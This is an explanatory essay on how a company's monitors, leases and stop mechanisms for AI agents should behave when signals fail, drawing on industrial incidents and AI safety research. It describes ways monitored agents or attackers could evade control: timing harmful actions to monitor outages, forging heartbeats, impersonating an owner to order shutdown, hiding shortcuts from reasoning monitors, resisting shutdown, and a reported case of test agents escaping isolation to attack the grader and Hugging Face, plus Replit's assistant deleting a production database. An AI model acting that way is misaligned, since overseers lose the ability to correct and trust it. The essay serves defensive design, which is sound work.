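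The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that the attackers wanted a safety system to operate unsafely while appearing normal. A monitor that approves every action while still sending heartbeats would give an attacker the same advantage over an AI company.

Bugs in the Triton malware exposed the attackers. Several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) attributes the shutdown to a failed check of the controllers' code. If the controllers had been designed to continue after a failed check, they might have kept running with Triton installed.

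The plant shut down in June and again in August. Staff blamed the first shutdown on a mechanical fault and called in investigators only after the second, according to an article reposted by the mailing list InfoSec News. The fail-closed default protected the plant in June, but nobody found the real cause, so the attackers kept their access for about two more months.

The FBI reports that after the August shutdown, the attackers got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded. Attackers who learn a company's defaults can plan their next attempt around them.

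### When the attacker chooses the moment

The example company used past outages to estimate q, the probability that silence hides real danger, at 2% for its halt-or-continue rule. Hardware faults happen at about the same rate whichever default the company chooses, but the rate of attacks may depend on the default.

Suppose the company lets agents on test copies continue during an outage because q, the share of outages that are hostile, is 2%, below the 10% threshold for halting them. If attackers find out, they might cause ten outages a year instead of one, alongside the usual 50 harmless ones. Then q is 10/60, or about 17%, so failing open has made the 2% estimate wrong, and the company should halt the agents instead.

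A company that has always failed closed might see few outages caused by attackers and wrongly conclude that failing open would be safe. Attackers may have rarely targeted its monitor because silencing it gains them little while the system fails closed.

Attackers can also choose a moment when the possible loss is unusually high, such as the few minutes when an agent has permission to change production systems. They can exploit grace periods too. If agents may continue for two minutes without a monitor, an attacker can repeatedly interrupt monitoring for slightly less than two minutes. The company could respond by limiting the total unwatched time, for instance to five minutes a day.

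Confirming evidence also becomes less reliable, because an attacker who wants the company to wipe its own machines can try to set off the intrusion sensor too. The company would then correctly conclude that it was under attack and still do what the attacker wanted.

### A two-player table

Suppose an attacker decides whether to cut the monitor's signal once in the coming year, and the company chooses its default beforehand. As before, there are 50 harmless outages a year, a full halt costs $2,000 and unwatched agents could do $500,000 of damage. The graded default, which blocks only software installation and production changes, costs $400 an outage and leaves $10,000 at risk. The company's losses for the year would be:

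| Default | Attacker leaves the signal alone | Attacker cuts the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | $0 | $500,000 |
| Fail closed | $100,000 | $102,000 |
| Graded | $20,000 | $30,400 |

Suppose cutting the signal costs the attacker $20,000, including the loss of access once the company notices, and a successful attack on a fail-open system earns $200,000. The attacker therefore cuts the signal if the company fails open, but not if it fails closed. But if the company fails closed and there are no attacks, it is paying $100,000 a year to halt for harmless faults. That gives it a reason to switch to failing open, which makes an attack profitable again.

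One solution is a mixed default, in which the system randomly decides whether to halt each time there is an outage. If it halts with probability p, the attacker earns (1 − p) × $200,000 per attack on average. Each attack costs the attacker $20,000, so attacking loses money on average when p is above 90%. Halting in 91% of outages would cost the company $91,000 a year, $9,000 less than halting every time.

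This small saving depends on the attacker knowing the policy and caring about the cost. A government-backed attacker with a large budget might well cut the signal anyway. If an attacker does, the company's average loss for the year is about $138,000, compared with $102,000 if it always halts.

The graded default is much better than either failing closed or randomising. It costs the company $20,000 in a year without an attack, and an attacker would have to spend $20,000 to do at most $10,000 of damage. Randomising makes sense mainly when the company can't separate risky actions from routine ones, for example because every command an agent runs goes to a production system.

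Some attackers only want to disrupt the company. If one of them cut the signal every day, halting the agents each time would cost $730,000 a year, more than the single attack on a fail-open system would cost. The graded default would reduce the yearly cost to $146,000 because most of the agents' work could continue.

### An agent that obeyed a stranger

An attacker may not have to cut the signal if the system accepts orders without proof of who sent them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues report attacks on AI agents that people could message on Discord, a chat service. In one attack, a researcher who didn't own the agent changed their display name to match the owner's.

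The agent had earlier noticed in a shared channel that the researcher's permanent account ID hadn't changed, and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of that exchange and accepted the name. It agreed to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and reassigned administrator access.

The demonstration shows the danger of letting an agent judge who may stop it, particularly if the false identity an outsider uses to stop the agent also lets them take control of it. A single demonstration can't show how often agents accept false identities. The example company's gateway could check stop orders itself, and the right to stop an agent shouldn't include the right to change its instructions or permissions.

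Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. This would partly solve the problem on Discord, but the fix is harder to apply when an agent works across several services with no common ID. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) similarly warns that an attacker can pose as a trusted agent if the protocol for messages between agents lacks strong authentication.

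Stop orders can also reach an agent indirectly. In another test in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent kept a link to a set of rules that an outsider could edit. The outsider added an "Agents' Security Test Day", on which the agent was to make other agents shut down. The agent then sent one of them a manipulative email, trying to get it to shut down. Checking that the email really came from the agent would not have revealed that an outsider had written the agent's instructions.

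### Protections that people switch off

False trips can do more lasting harm if people respond by disabling the protection. DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's accident insurers, describes a study in which about 1,000 safety experts estimated that people had tampered, permanently or temporarily, with the protective devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. EUROGIP's *Germany handling of machine safety devices in question* reports that a later survey, which DGUV dates to between 2020 and 2022, put the share at more than a quarter. The surveys may not be comparable, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that tampering became less common.

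These figures cover all kinds of tampering. False trips are one of several causes, and much of the tampering is done to make work easier or faster. Machine Design's *Defeat the Safety Interlock, Lose a Hand* (2014) lists false activation and unreliable switches among the common excuses, alongside convenience and higher output. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (2022), Hofmann mostly blames the machine's design, because workers resent a guard that makes cleaning or repairs difficult.

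The Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, is a more direct example. Its chief electronics technician testified that the crew had kept the general alarm "inhibited" for a year so that false alarms wouldn't wake people, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010). In this mode, gas detectors still reported to the control panel, according to gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, but a person had to sound the alarm.

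Transocean, the rig's owner, disputed that disabling the fire alarm system was a safety oversight or a matter of convenience. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *Rig worker fire alarm system on Gulf rig disabled before oil spill*, it said the individual alarms worked and the bridge monitored them. A US Coast Guard official told Congress that bypassed gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems may have made the accident worse, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *JIT found possible operating lapses on Macondo rig, panel told* (2011).

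Software engineers can disable a check more easily than a factory worker can remove a guard. Many Claude Code users, for instance, wrote rules that approved almost any command. An attacker could cause false trips until the company's staff switch the monitor to fail open. If staff leave it that way for a tenth of the year, an attack at a random time has a 10% chance of finding it open, but an attacker who can tell when the setting has changed can always attack during that period.

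### Signed and numbered messages

Attackers can't easily forge a digitally signed heartbeat without the secret key. A checksum detects accidental errors but doesn't prevent forgery, because anyone can calculate it. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, a US government security advisory, describes this weakness in the radio link between the front and rear of American trains. A forged command could stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail. CISA knew of no such attack, and the rail industry is working on replacement equipment.

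Numbering the messages prevents an attacker from passing off a recorded heartbeat as a new one. The Agent Status Protocol draft by Gosmar and colleagues requires the server to ignore any message it has already processed and to stop older messages from overwriting a newer status. The server rejects an agent's report about another agent unless the sender has explicit permission to make it. The draft also restricts who can read the status information, because an attacker could use it to see when systems fail.

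The main drawback is having to manage the keys. Gosmar and colleagues leave it to each company to decide how to issue, replace and cancel credentials. After the false alarm, Taiwan's railway updated its radio identifiers, added identity checks and began detecting radios that register from unexpected places, according to SETN's *男大生駭無線電害高鐵急停 鐵道局調查結果「抓出3缺失」高鐵：已改善*. Attackers can also target whoever issues the credentials. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* describes a flaw in one issuer's email checks that could give attackers valid certificates for any major website.

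Signatures can also cause false trips. If the monitor's key expires, the gateway will reject its heartbeats and may halt all 200 agents. A real stop order could fail for the same reason. The company could therefore accept weaker proof for pausing one agent than for halting them all, and require the strongest proof for starting them again. Signatures also can't stop an attacker from blocking messages, so the company still needs a sensible default for when messages stop arriving.

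### Separate networks and suppliers

The attackers behind Triton reached the safety controllers through other networks at the plant. The FBI recommends isolating safety systems and using one-way gateways, which let data out but no commands in. An AI company could similarly keep its monitor on a network that the agents can't reach, but this slows repairs. If the monitor crashes at night, an engineer at home may have to travel to the site to restart it.

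Using separate suppliers forces an attacker to find more than one flaw. Triton worked only on one controller model running particular software versions, although the FBI warned that attackers could design something similar for other products. The example company could buy its main and backup monitors from different suppliers and run them on different AI models, but it would then pay for two products, and its engineers would have less practice with each. Voting between several channels helps against an attacker only if the attacker can't reach enough of them to decide the vote.

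### Limits on one event

The company could limit how many agents a single order or alarm can halt. Perez observes that when everyone present can stop a machine, somebody can do so without cause. With a limit of 20 agents, a forged order to stop all 200 would halt 20 and put the other 180 under the graded restrictions until a second person confirmed the order. At the earlier prices, the forgery would cost the company about $560 instead of $2,000.

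In a real emergency, however, those 180 agents could take 2,160 more low-risk actions for every minute the second person took to respond. The limit also conflicts with leases, which expire on every machine if the server that renews them stops responding. The company could resolve this conflict by having an expired lease first restrict an agent, then halt it a few minutes later. This causes less disruption if the alarm is false, but an attacker who knows which actions are still allowed can use that time, so the monitor should afterwards review any actions taken during it.

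### Manual reset and alerts

With a manual reset, halted agents stay halted until a person restarts them. This gives somebody a reason to look for the cause, which the plant's staff failed to find after the first Triton shutdown. The attacker also must not be able to perform the reset. In the Agent Status Protocol, an agent can't lift its own quarantine, and only a component with the same or higher authority than the one that imposed the quarantine can lift it.

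If the engineer takes 30 minutes to respond to each of the 50 harmless outages, the agents lose 25 hours of work a year. Requiring a manual reset only for the five outages that last longer than two minutes would cut the loss to two and a half hours. But an attacker could avoid the reset by keeping interruptions short, so the company should also require a reset after, say, the third outage in a day, or whenever a message fails its signature check.

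Short outages should produce an alert even if the monitor recovers by itself. At fifty a year, or about one a week, an engineer can investigate each one. An attacker who causes many more could bury the important alerts, so the system should group alerts and report the pattern, such as six interruptions in one night. It should send these alerts over a different network from the heartbeats, since an attacker may have cut the heartbeat network.

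Changes to the protection itself need alerts too. The FBI recommends an alarm on operators' screens whenever the key switch on a safety controller is in the "program" position. The example company could alert a second engineer whenever somebody switches a check off or sets it to fail open, and make the change expire after an hour. Engineers would have to renew the change during longer repairs, which is a nuisance.

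## How the monitored AI could exploit the defaults

An outside attacker has to find out a company's defaults, but the company's own AI agents may learn them during ordinary work because they read its code and receive the gateway's error messages. Claude Code, for example, gives its agent an error message when the classifier is down.

An agent may also supply the signal that determines how the monitoring system responds to it. Under the Agent Status Protocol, agents send their own heartbeats and raise their own progress counters, so a dashboard shows only what each agent reports about itself.

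An agent that can recognise an outage can time its harmful actions to fall within one. Suppose the example company's monitor is down for 10 hours a year. A harmful action at a random time has about a 0.1% chance of falling within an outage, but the chance is 100% if the agent acts harmfully only during outages. The company's 2% estimate of q, the chance that an outage hides real danger, would be far too low for such an agent.

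An agent can also become too useful to stop. When a halt costs $2,000, the company's rule favours halting at any q above 0.4%. If the company comes to rely on its agents so heavily that a halt costs $20,000, the threshold rises to 4%, and the rule favours letting the agents run at a q of 2%. This reliance can grow without any plan by the agents, but an agent that gains from running has a reason to encourage it. *Human Control* (2023) allows for this in its model of shutdown, where the AI first makes a decision that can influence the person's instruction and then decides whether to obey it.

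### What each default rewards

An agent usually achieves more by running than by stopping, but there are exceptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for AI systems, points out that if shutdown is worth zero, an agent does better by shutting itself down whenever it expects to lose points by continuing. A coding agent with a penalty for every failed test might be in that position. The defaults create different incentives for the two kinds of agent:

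| Default | If the agent gains by running | If the agent gains by stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | An outage lets it act without review | An outage brings it nothing |
| Fail-closed | It gains if the signal continues, even from a broken monitor | It gains if the signal stops |
| Fail-deadly | It has the most to lose from silence, so the most reason to interfere beforehand | Silence ends its work, at great cost to the company |
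| Lease | It gains from anything that secures a renewal | It gains by letting the lease lapse |

Failing open is the worst choice for an agent that might misbehave, because it rewards the agent for silencing the monitor or waiting for the monitor to fail. Failing closed gives most agents a reason to keep the monitor's signal running. An agent might do this by reporting that the monitor's disk is nearly full, which helps the company, or by sending a false signal, which harms it.

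The graded default weakens both incentives, because an outage gives the agent no dangerous freedom and costs it little of its routine work.

### Learning from interruptions

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied these incentives in 2016 for reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding some outcomes more than others. A summary from the AI safety research institute MIRI, *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), explains that an agent may learn to seek interruptions, or to avoid those that cost it reward, for example by disabling the red button used to interrupt it.

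Whether interruptions change an agent's behavior depends on how it learns. Suppose a fast way of doing a task earns 10 points, but an operator interrupts half of the attempts, which then earn nothing. A slower way earns 8 points and is never interrupted. An agent using a method called Sarsa learns from what it did, interruptions included, so it values the fast way at 5 and learns to choose the slower one. An agent using another method, Q-learning, values each step by the best action available next, even if an interruption prevented it from taking that action. It still values the fast way at 10, so the interruptions don't change its choice.

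Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is "safely interruptible" and that a small change can give Sarsa the same property. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that a safely interruptible agent must learn the behaviour that would earn the most reward if no interruption ever happened again. The proof requires the agent to keep exploring and interruptions to fail sometimes at first, but less often as training continues.

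Training shouldn't penalize an agent for being halted by a dead-man switch. If the example company trains a new model on records of its agents' work and scores every task cut short by a lapsed lease as a failure, it teaches the model to avoid lapsed leases. The company could instead leave those tasks out of the training data.

The proof only partly covers today's agents. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes these methods as not safely interruptible by default, although a simple modification sometimes fixes this. A language model can also work out that a halt would stop it finishing a task, even if no halt has ever reduced its reward. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposed hiding the interruption by making the agent believe it is still working and earning reward, which works only while the agent can't tell the difference.

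### Uncertainty as a reason to comply

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes a case in which a robot gains by leaving its off switch alone. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to press the switch. The robot doesn't know how much the person values the action.

Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the action gains 10 points and a 20% chance that it loses 30. Acting at once yields an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits and the person stops only harmful actions, it gains 10 points in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 8.

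The incentive to leave the switch working disappears if the robot is certain of the action's value. If the robot is sure the action is worth 10 points but the person presses the switch by mistake 5% of the time, it expects only 9.5 points from waiting, so it does better by disabling the switch. A more capable agent may well be more certain of its own judgment, which makes this incentive an unreliable way to control one.

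A dead-man switch weakens the argument further. The robot learns that an action was probably harmful when a person presses the off switch, but not when a network fault drops a few heartbeats and triggers a halt. It still values the action at 2 points, so it would do better by bypassing the halt than by staying off permanently. If an engineer then reviews the action, waiting is again worth 8 points, minus whatever is lost through the delay. An automatic halt should therefore lead to a prompt human decision. Frequent false trips worsen the problem by making a halt weaker evidence that anything is wrong.

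### Preventing or causing a halt

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley reached a more pessimistic result, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, or make someone more or less likely to press it. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices, and cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one.

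With a dead-man switch, an agent prevents a press by keeping the signal going and causes one by letting it drop. The theorem implies that an agent able to influence the signal will leave it alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

Thornley also proved that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. Suppose tampering would cut the chance of a halt from 10% to 1%. An agent that expects to complete 1,000 more tasks gains 90 of them on average, while an agent that counts only its next 10 tasks gains 0.9. If tampering means giving up the equivalent of five tasks, only the patient agent benefits. This is another argument for short assignments and for the limited lifespans that Reid and colleagues recommend.

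Thorstad accepts most of Thornley's assumptions for the sake of argument but notes that one could naturally reply by rejecting the one about tampering. Training might give an agent a preference against touching the button, whatever the outcome. An agent's preferences can also depend on what people ask. For example, Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to.

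Thorstad also argues that the theory needs further assumptions before it supports claims about catastrophe, and that attempts to build compliant agents considerably reduce performance. An external dead-man switch avoids that loss because it leaves the model unchanged.

Some attempts to cause a halt are acceptable. Thorstad drops Thornley's requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, since people would want a dangerous agent to encourage one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that an agent never block a shutdown that the person wants or cause one that the person doesn't. An agent that finds its own script deleting the wrong records and asks the gateway to pause it meets this requirement. The example company should accept such requests from any agent, because a mistaken pause does little harm.

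### An AI that tries to switch itself off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal, and useful work a secondary goal for when it can't shut itself down. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), and if it escapes the inner one, it reaches a button that switches it off. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as possible but keep the inner one weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it. For instance, visiting a particular public website might be enough to escape. If the AI ever gained unrestricted web access, its quickest route to its main goal would be to visit that site and shut down.

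Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI, if four assumptions hold:

1. Below every dangerous level of ability is a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
3. That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. The developers then stop making stronger AI.

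Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". The second fails if ability increases suddenly. The third fails if earlier training to complete every objective leads the AI to finish its work before shutting down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way the third could fail, in which an agent comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake and stays on to keep taking them.

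The fourth assumption concerns people, and I would not expect a company to keep to it without outside pressure.

A company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the product stays on. Conitzer also worries that people could come to depend on an AI that reaches the button years later, and that an AI might waste effort trying to escape. Conitzer expects that designers could prevent this wasted effort by making it clearly better for the AI to give up after a short attempt.

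Such an AI would treat a dead-man switch as another way to get itself shut down. Under a fail-closed default, it would gain by silencing the monitor. The company would lose work, but the agent would be safely off. Under a fail-deadly default, it might trigger a wipe of every machine to stop itself. Conitzer wants the AI to shut down gracefully and quickly for a similar reason, since an AI whose only goal is shutdown might accept any amount of damage along the way.

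### Evidence from tests and one incident

In experiments Thorstad reviews, some models kept working past a shutdown notice to finish a task, but the settings were artificial and clearer instructions removed most of the resistance. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's newer model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

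An incident in July 2026 involved a grading program rather than an off switch. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents with reduced safeguards. According to Perez, the agents were meant to be isolated from one another but set up a message board, reached the open internet and tried to evade the grading program. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the grading program worked.

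Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The test shows that agents can target the system that checks them, and that a separation designed to keep them from that system may fail in practice. Because it was a test of hacking skills, it doesn't show how often ordinary coding agents would do this.

### When the signal arrives but loses its meaning

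Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that seeing this reasoning, and not only actions and outputs, made a monitor much better at catching reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded.

Training can spoil this signal. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

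Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training and 1,260 over the same amount of work at the end, an increase in line with the signs in its solutions. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts would have found 888 at the start and about 801 at the end, so it would have reported a drop of about 10% when the actual number had risen by 26%.

A timeout can't catch this fault, because the reasoning still arrives on time. The penalty was probably the cause, since mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning. Google measured this on a run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to the models people use. Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

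Some models may not need a penalty to leave things out of their written reasoning. According to Cheng, Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of how well models can control that reasoning. The benchmark didn't exist when Google released the model, so nobody knew about the ability at the time.

The example company should therefore keep its monitor's verdicts on reasoning out of its agents' training rewards. The company would lose some useful training data, but it could still correct an agent by grading its finished code. Planted test cases would help reveal the fault only if some of them paired a harmful action with innocent-looking reasoning.

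### Defaults written into the model

Developers also try to build defaults into the models themselves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that if Claude has strong evidence that someone has compromised its legitimate overseers, for example by stealing the model, it should withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown. Losing legitimate oversight therefore gives the model no new authority, as under the US rule for armed drones that lose contact with their operators.

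The 2025 text of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires an agreed scope for autonomous work. The scope covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. It also includes a shutdown timer, which is in effect a lease that the model applies to itself. Once a set time has passed or a set condition is met, the model must stop acting until somebody confirms a new scope.

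Such defaults are most useful when a model is stolen. A thief can run it without the company's gateway, leases or monitor, and chip licences don't yet exist, so the model's own training may be the only safeguard left. A model can also use judgment, unlike a timer. In the database migration, for example, it could finish the two-minute switch to the new table before stopping.

However, these defaults depend on the model, which the company is trying to guard against. Training that gave the model the wrong goals may also have failed to instil the right defaults, and a thief can retrain a stolen model to remove them. The model must also judge whether its overseers are legitimate. An attacker could fake evidence of a compromise to make all 200 agents passive, or impersonate an overseer to keep them working.

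Even well-trained models don't follow instructions every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

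If each of the example company's agents obeyed a shutdown timer 99% of the time, about two of the 200 would keep working after each deadline. Agents that share a model may also fail together, so the number could be zero on most days and 200 on one. The company should choose its timeouts and thresholds as if these defaults didn't exist, and treat them as an extra layer of protection.

### Keeping the signal out of the agent's reach

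*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety engineering method that models a system as a controller, the process it controls, sensors and actuators. At the example company, the gateway is the controller, the agents are the process, the monitor is a sensor and the stop mechanism is an actuator. An agent that can influence the monitor's signal becomes part of the sensor that monitors it. The company can prevent this by ensuring that no agent produces, carries or can read the signal that governs it.

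The gateway should count agents' actions itself and renew their leases only when the monitor signals it to, so that it doesn't depend on signals the agents produce. Agents can still send heartbeats, which are useful for detecting crashes, but the company should let an agent's own reports only tighten its restrictions. For example, the gateway can pause an agent that reports being stuck, but it shouldn't extend an agent's lease because the agent reports that all is well.

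A company whose agents write code will find it harder to keep them from carrying the heartbeat signal. The agents may maintain the network settings, the login system or the software library the monitor uses, any of which could affect the signal. The company needs to list everything the signal passes through and require a person to approve any change to those components. A separate network and separate accounts shorten the list, but somebody has to maintain them.

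An agent that can't tell whether the monitor is working can't as easily time a harmful action to an outage. To hide outages, the gateway could return the same refusal whether the monitor has rejected a command or has crashed. This makes honest agents less efficient, because they can't tell whether to retry or try something else. An agent may also still guess that something is wrong when every risky command fails at once. The default should therefore be acceptable even if the agent knows about the outage, which rules out failing open but allows failing closed on risky actions.

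Keeping agents away from the monitor also prevents them from repairing it. An influential 2015 definition of a "corrigible" AI, quoted by Thorstad, includes a tendency to repair broken safety measures. An agent may well be the quickest way to fix a monitor that crashes at 3 a.m., but an agent with the access to repair its monitor could also weaken it. The company could let agents report the fault and draft a repair, and have the on-call engineer check and install it while the backup monitor watches the agents.

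## Testing the defaults and checking them against the law

A default that looks sound can still fail, for example because the gateway ignores a setting or an agent has a second route to the database. The example company can find such faults by deliberately cutting off each signal and measuring what happens. It also needs rules for restarting its agents afterwards and an understanding of what the law requires.

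### One row for each signal

The company should start with a table of every signal its defaults depend on. Part of it might look like this:

| Signal | Timeout | Default | Owner | Last tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's heartbeat | 30 seconds | Block software installation and production changes | Monitoring team | 9 November |
| Monitor's verdict on a risky command | 2 seconds | Refuse the command | Gateway team | 9 November |
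| Lease renewal | 60 seconds | Stop the agent | Platform team | 16 November |
| Engineer's reply to a medium alert | 5 minutes | Alert the second engineer | On-call manager | 2 October |
| Confirmation of a stop order | 10 seconds | Refuse all the agent's commands | Nobody | Never |

The default in the last row needs attention first, because nobody has tested it or is responsible for testing it. Manheim and Homewood recommend that companies document how they supervise an AI system, what the supervision is for and how it achieves that purpose. They also propose a scale for grading how mature the supervision is. A default that is written down but has no test date deserves a low grade on any such scale.

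### Cutting off each signal

A test of one row could work as follows:

1. Engineers choose a group of agents that work on test copies.
2. They block the signal and note the time.
3. They record the last action that the default should have prevented, using the tools' own logs. A message from the gateway that the agents have stopped isn't enough.
4. They look for anything still running or locked, such as sub-agents, scheduled jobs and open database connections.
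5. They restore the signal and check that no agent resumes without permission.

Each signal can fail in several ways. The monitor's heartbeats can stop, arrive a minute late, carry an invalid signature or continue while the reviewing code is frozen. Cisco's DefenseClaw has separate settings for an unreachable service and a garbled answer, so testing one does not test the other.

The measured time often differs from the designed time. The 60-second lease should limit 200 agents to 2,400 actions after their last renewal. If a test finds that agents can keep writing for 95 seconds through open connections, the real limit is 3,800. The company should plan around the slowest of several runs, since the average understates the worst case. Microsoft similarly asks developers, in its Responsible AI Standard (quoted by Perez), to record how long a rollback takes to reach every endpoint.

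Repetition matters even more when the test involves an AI monitor's judgment. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring caught eight every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only in some trials. A single trial would have been misleading for those 12.

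### Drills and false trips

An announced test shows whether the software works, but not how the engineer would respond to a real alert, because the engineer is awake and waiting for it. To test the people, the company has to silence a signal without warning them, including at night. One person who knows about the drill should be ready to end it, and a backup monitor should keep watching the agents. Engineers should treat every silence as real, because a real outage could begin on the night of a drill.

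Some drills should test what happens when nobody answers an alert. Axios reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company told its responders to pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Responders who are unsure must therefore pause the activity, but somebody still has to be there to do it. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

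A few successful drills prove little. If engineers answer ten out of ten drills, the chance that they miss an alert could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The company should also count false trips and compare them with its forecast. With a limit of four missed heartbeats, it expected about six false trips a year. Six in a month would suggest that losses come in bursts. None in a year would also be suspicious, because the chance of that is only about 0.25% if the forecast is right. The network may be better than expected, or somebody may have disconnected the trip.

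The design is ready when every row has an owner, a recent test and a measured time within its limit, and when false trips are rare enough that staff won't be tempted to switch the protection off. If the gateway, the monitor or the network changes, the affected rows need to be tested again.

### Protection that fails unseen

A stop mechanism may sit unused for months, and regular tests limit how long a fault in it stays hidden.

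Suppose hidden faults occur at a rate of λ a year, and the company tests the mechanism every T years and repairs any fault at once. The chance of a fault between two tests is about λ × T. Because the fault is equally likely to begin at any point between them, it lasts for half the interval on average before the next test reveals it. The share of time for which the protection doesn't work is therefore:

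average unavailability = λ × T / 2

With 0.1 hidden failures a year, or one every ten years, yearly tests give an unavailability of 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%. Monthly tests reduce it to about 0.4%. This approximation works well when the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests is small.

More frequent testing eventually stops helping. If each test takes the mechanism out of service for an hour, daily tests would disable it for about 4.2% of the year. At this failure rate, testing every two to three weeks gives the lowest total downtime, just under 0.5%. The company can test more often if it pauses the agents during each test.

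The formula also assumes that every test finds every fault. Suppose a quick monthly test can detect 90% of faults, and only a full yearly drill reveals the rest. Unavailability is then about 0.9%, and more than half of it comes from the 10% of faults that the monthly test misses. The Tangara's 90-day pedal test also could not detect every fault.

A second stop mechanism helps, particularly if the company tests the two on different dates. If it tests both once a year on the same day, two independent mechanisms are both broken about 0.33% of the time. If the company still tests each one yearly but spaces the two tests six months apart, the figure falls to 0.21%, because the two are never both a full year past their last test.

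### Finding the defaults nobody wrote down

Tests cover only the signals in the table. To look for gaps, the company can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Barrett and colleagues apply to AI. STPA builds on an accident model called STAMP, which treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety limits. Such a failure can happen even when every component works as designed, so checking the components one by one may not reveal the danger.

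The analysis starts from the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Analysts then map who or what controls the system, ask how each control action could be unsafe, and look for the causes. In a worked example about a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats, Barrett and colleagues look for these causes in each part of the control loop in turn. Examining the sensor raises the question of what the controller should do if it stops receiving information.

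STPA normally considers four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For the example company's order to pause its agents, they reveal several gaps:

| How the pause could be unsafe | Example | Decision still missing |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | The gateway that orders the pause has crashed | What stops agents that can bypass the gateway |
| It happens when it does harm | An agent is halfway through switching the website to a new table | Whether the agent may finish the switch |
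| It happens too late or in the wrong order | The system cancels a password that it needs to remove a deletion job | Which step comes first |
| It ends too soon | Heartbeats return, but the monitor has loaded an empty rule file | What evidence permits a restart |

Barrett and colleagues focus on a simple control loop in normal operation. They leave systems with several AI agents, or with a mix of human and AI controllers, for later work. The example company has both, so it would also need to map the links between agents and between the engineer and the gateway. The published example illustrates the method but doesn't measure how many faults it would find in practice.

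### Who may restart the agents, and when

Halted agents shouldn't all resume as soon as the monitor's heartbeat returns. The company could restart them in stages:

1. The monitor reviews 20 planted test cases and must catch at least 18.
2. An engineer confirms the cause of the outage. If the cause is unknown, a second engineer must also approve the restart.
3. The system discards expired approvals and checks that each agent's saved plan still matches the files and databases it will change.
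4. Ten agents resume routine work for 15 minutes, then 50, then all 200. Permission to change production systems returns last.

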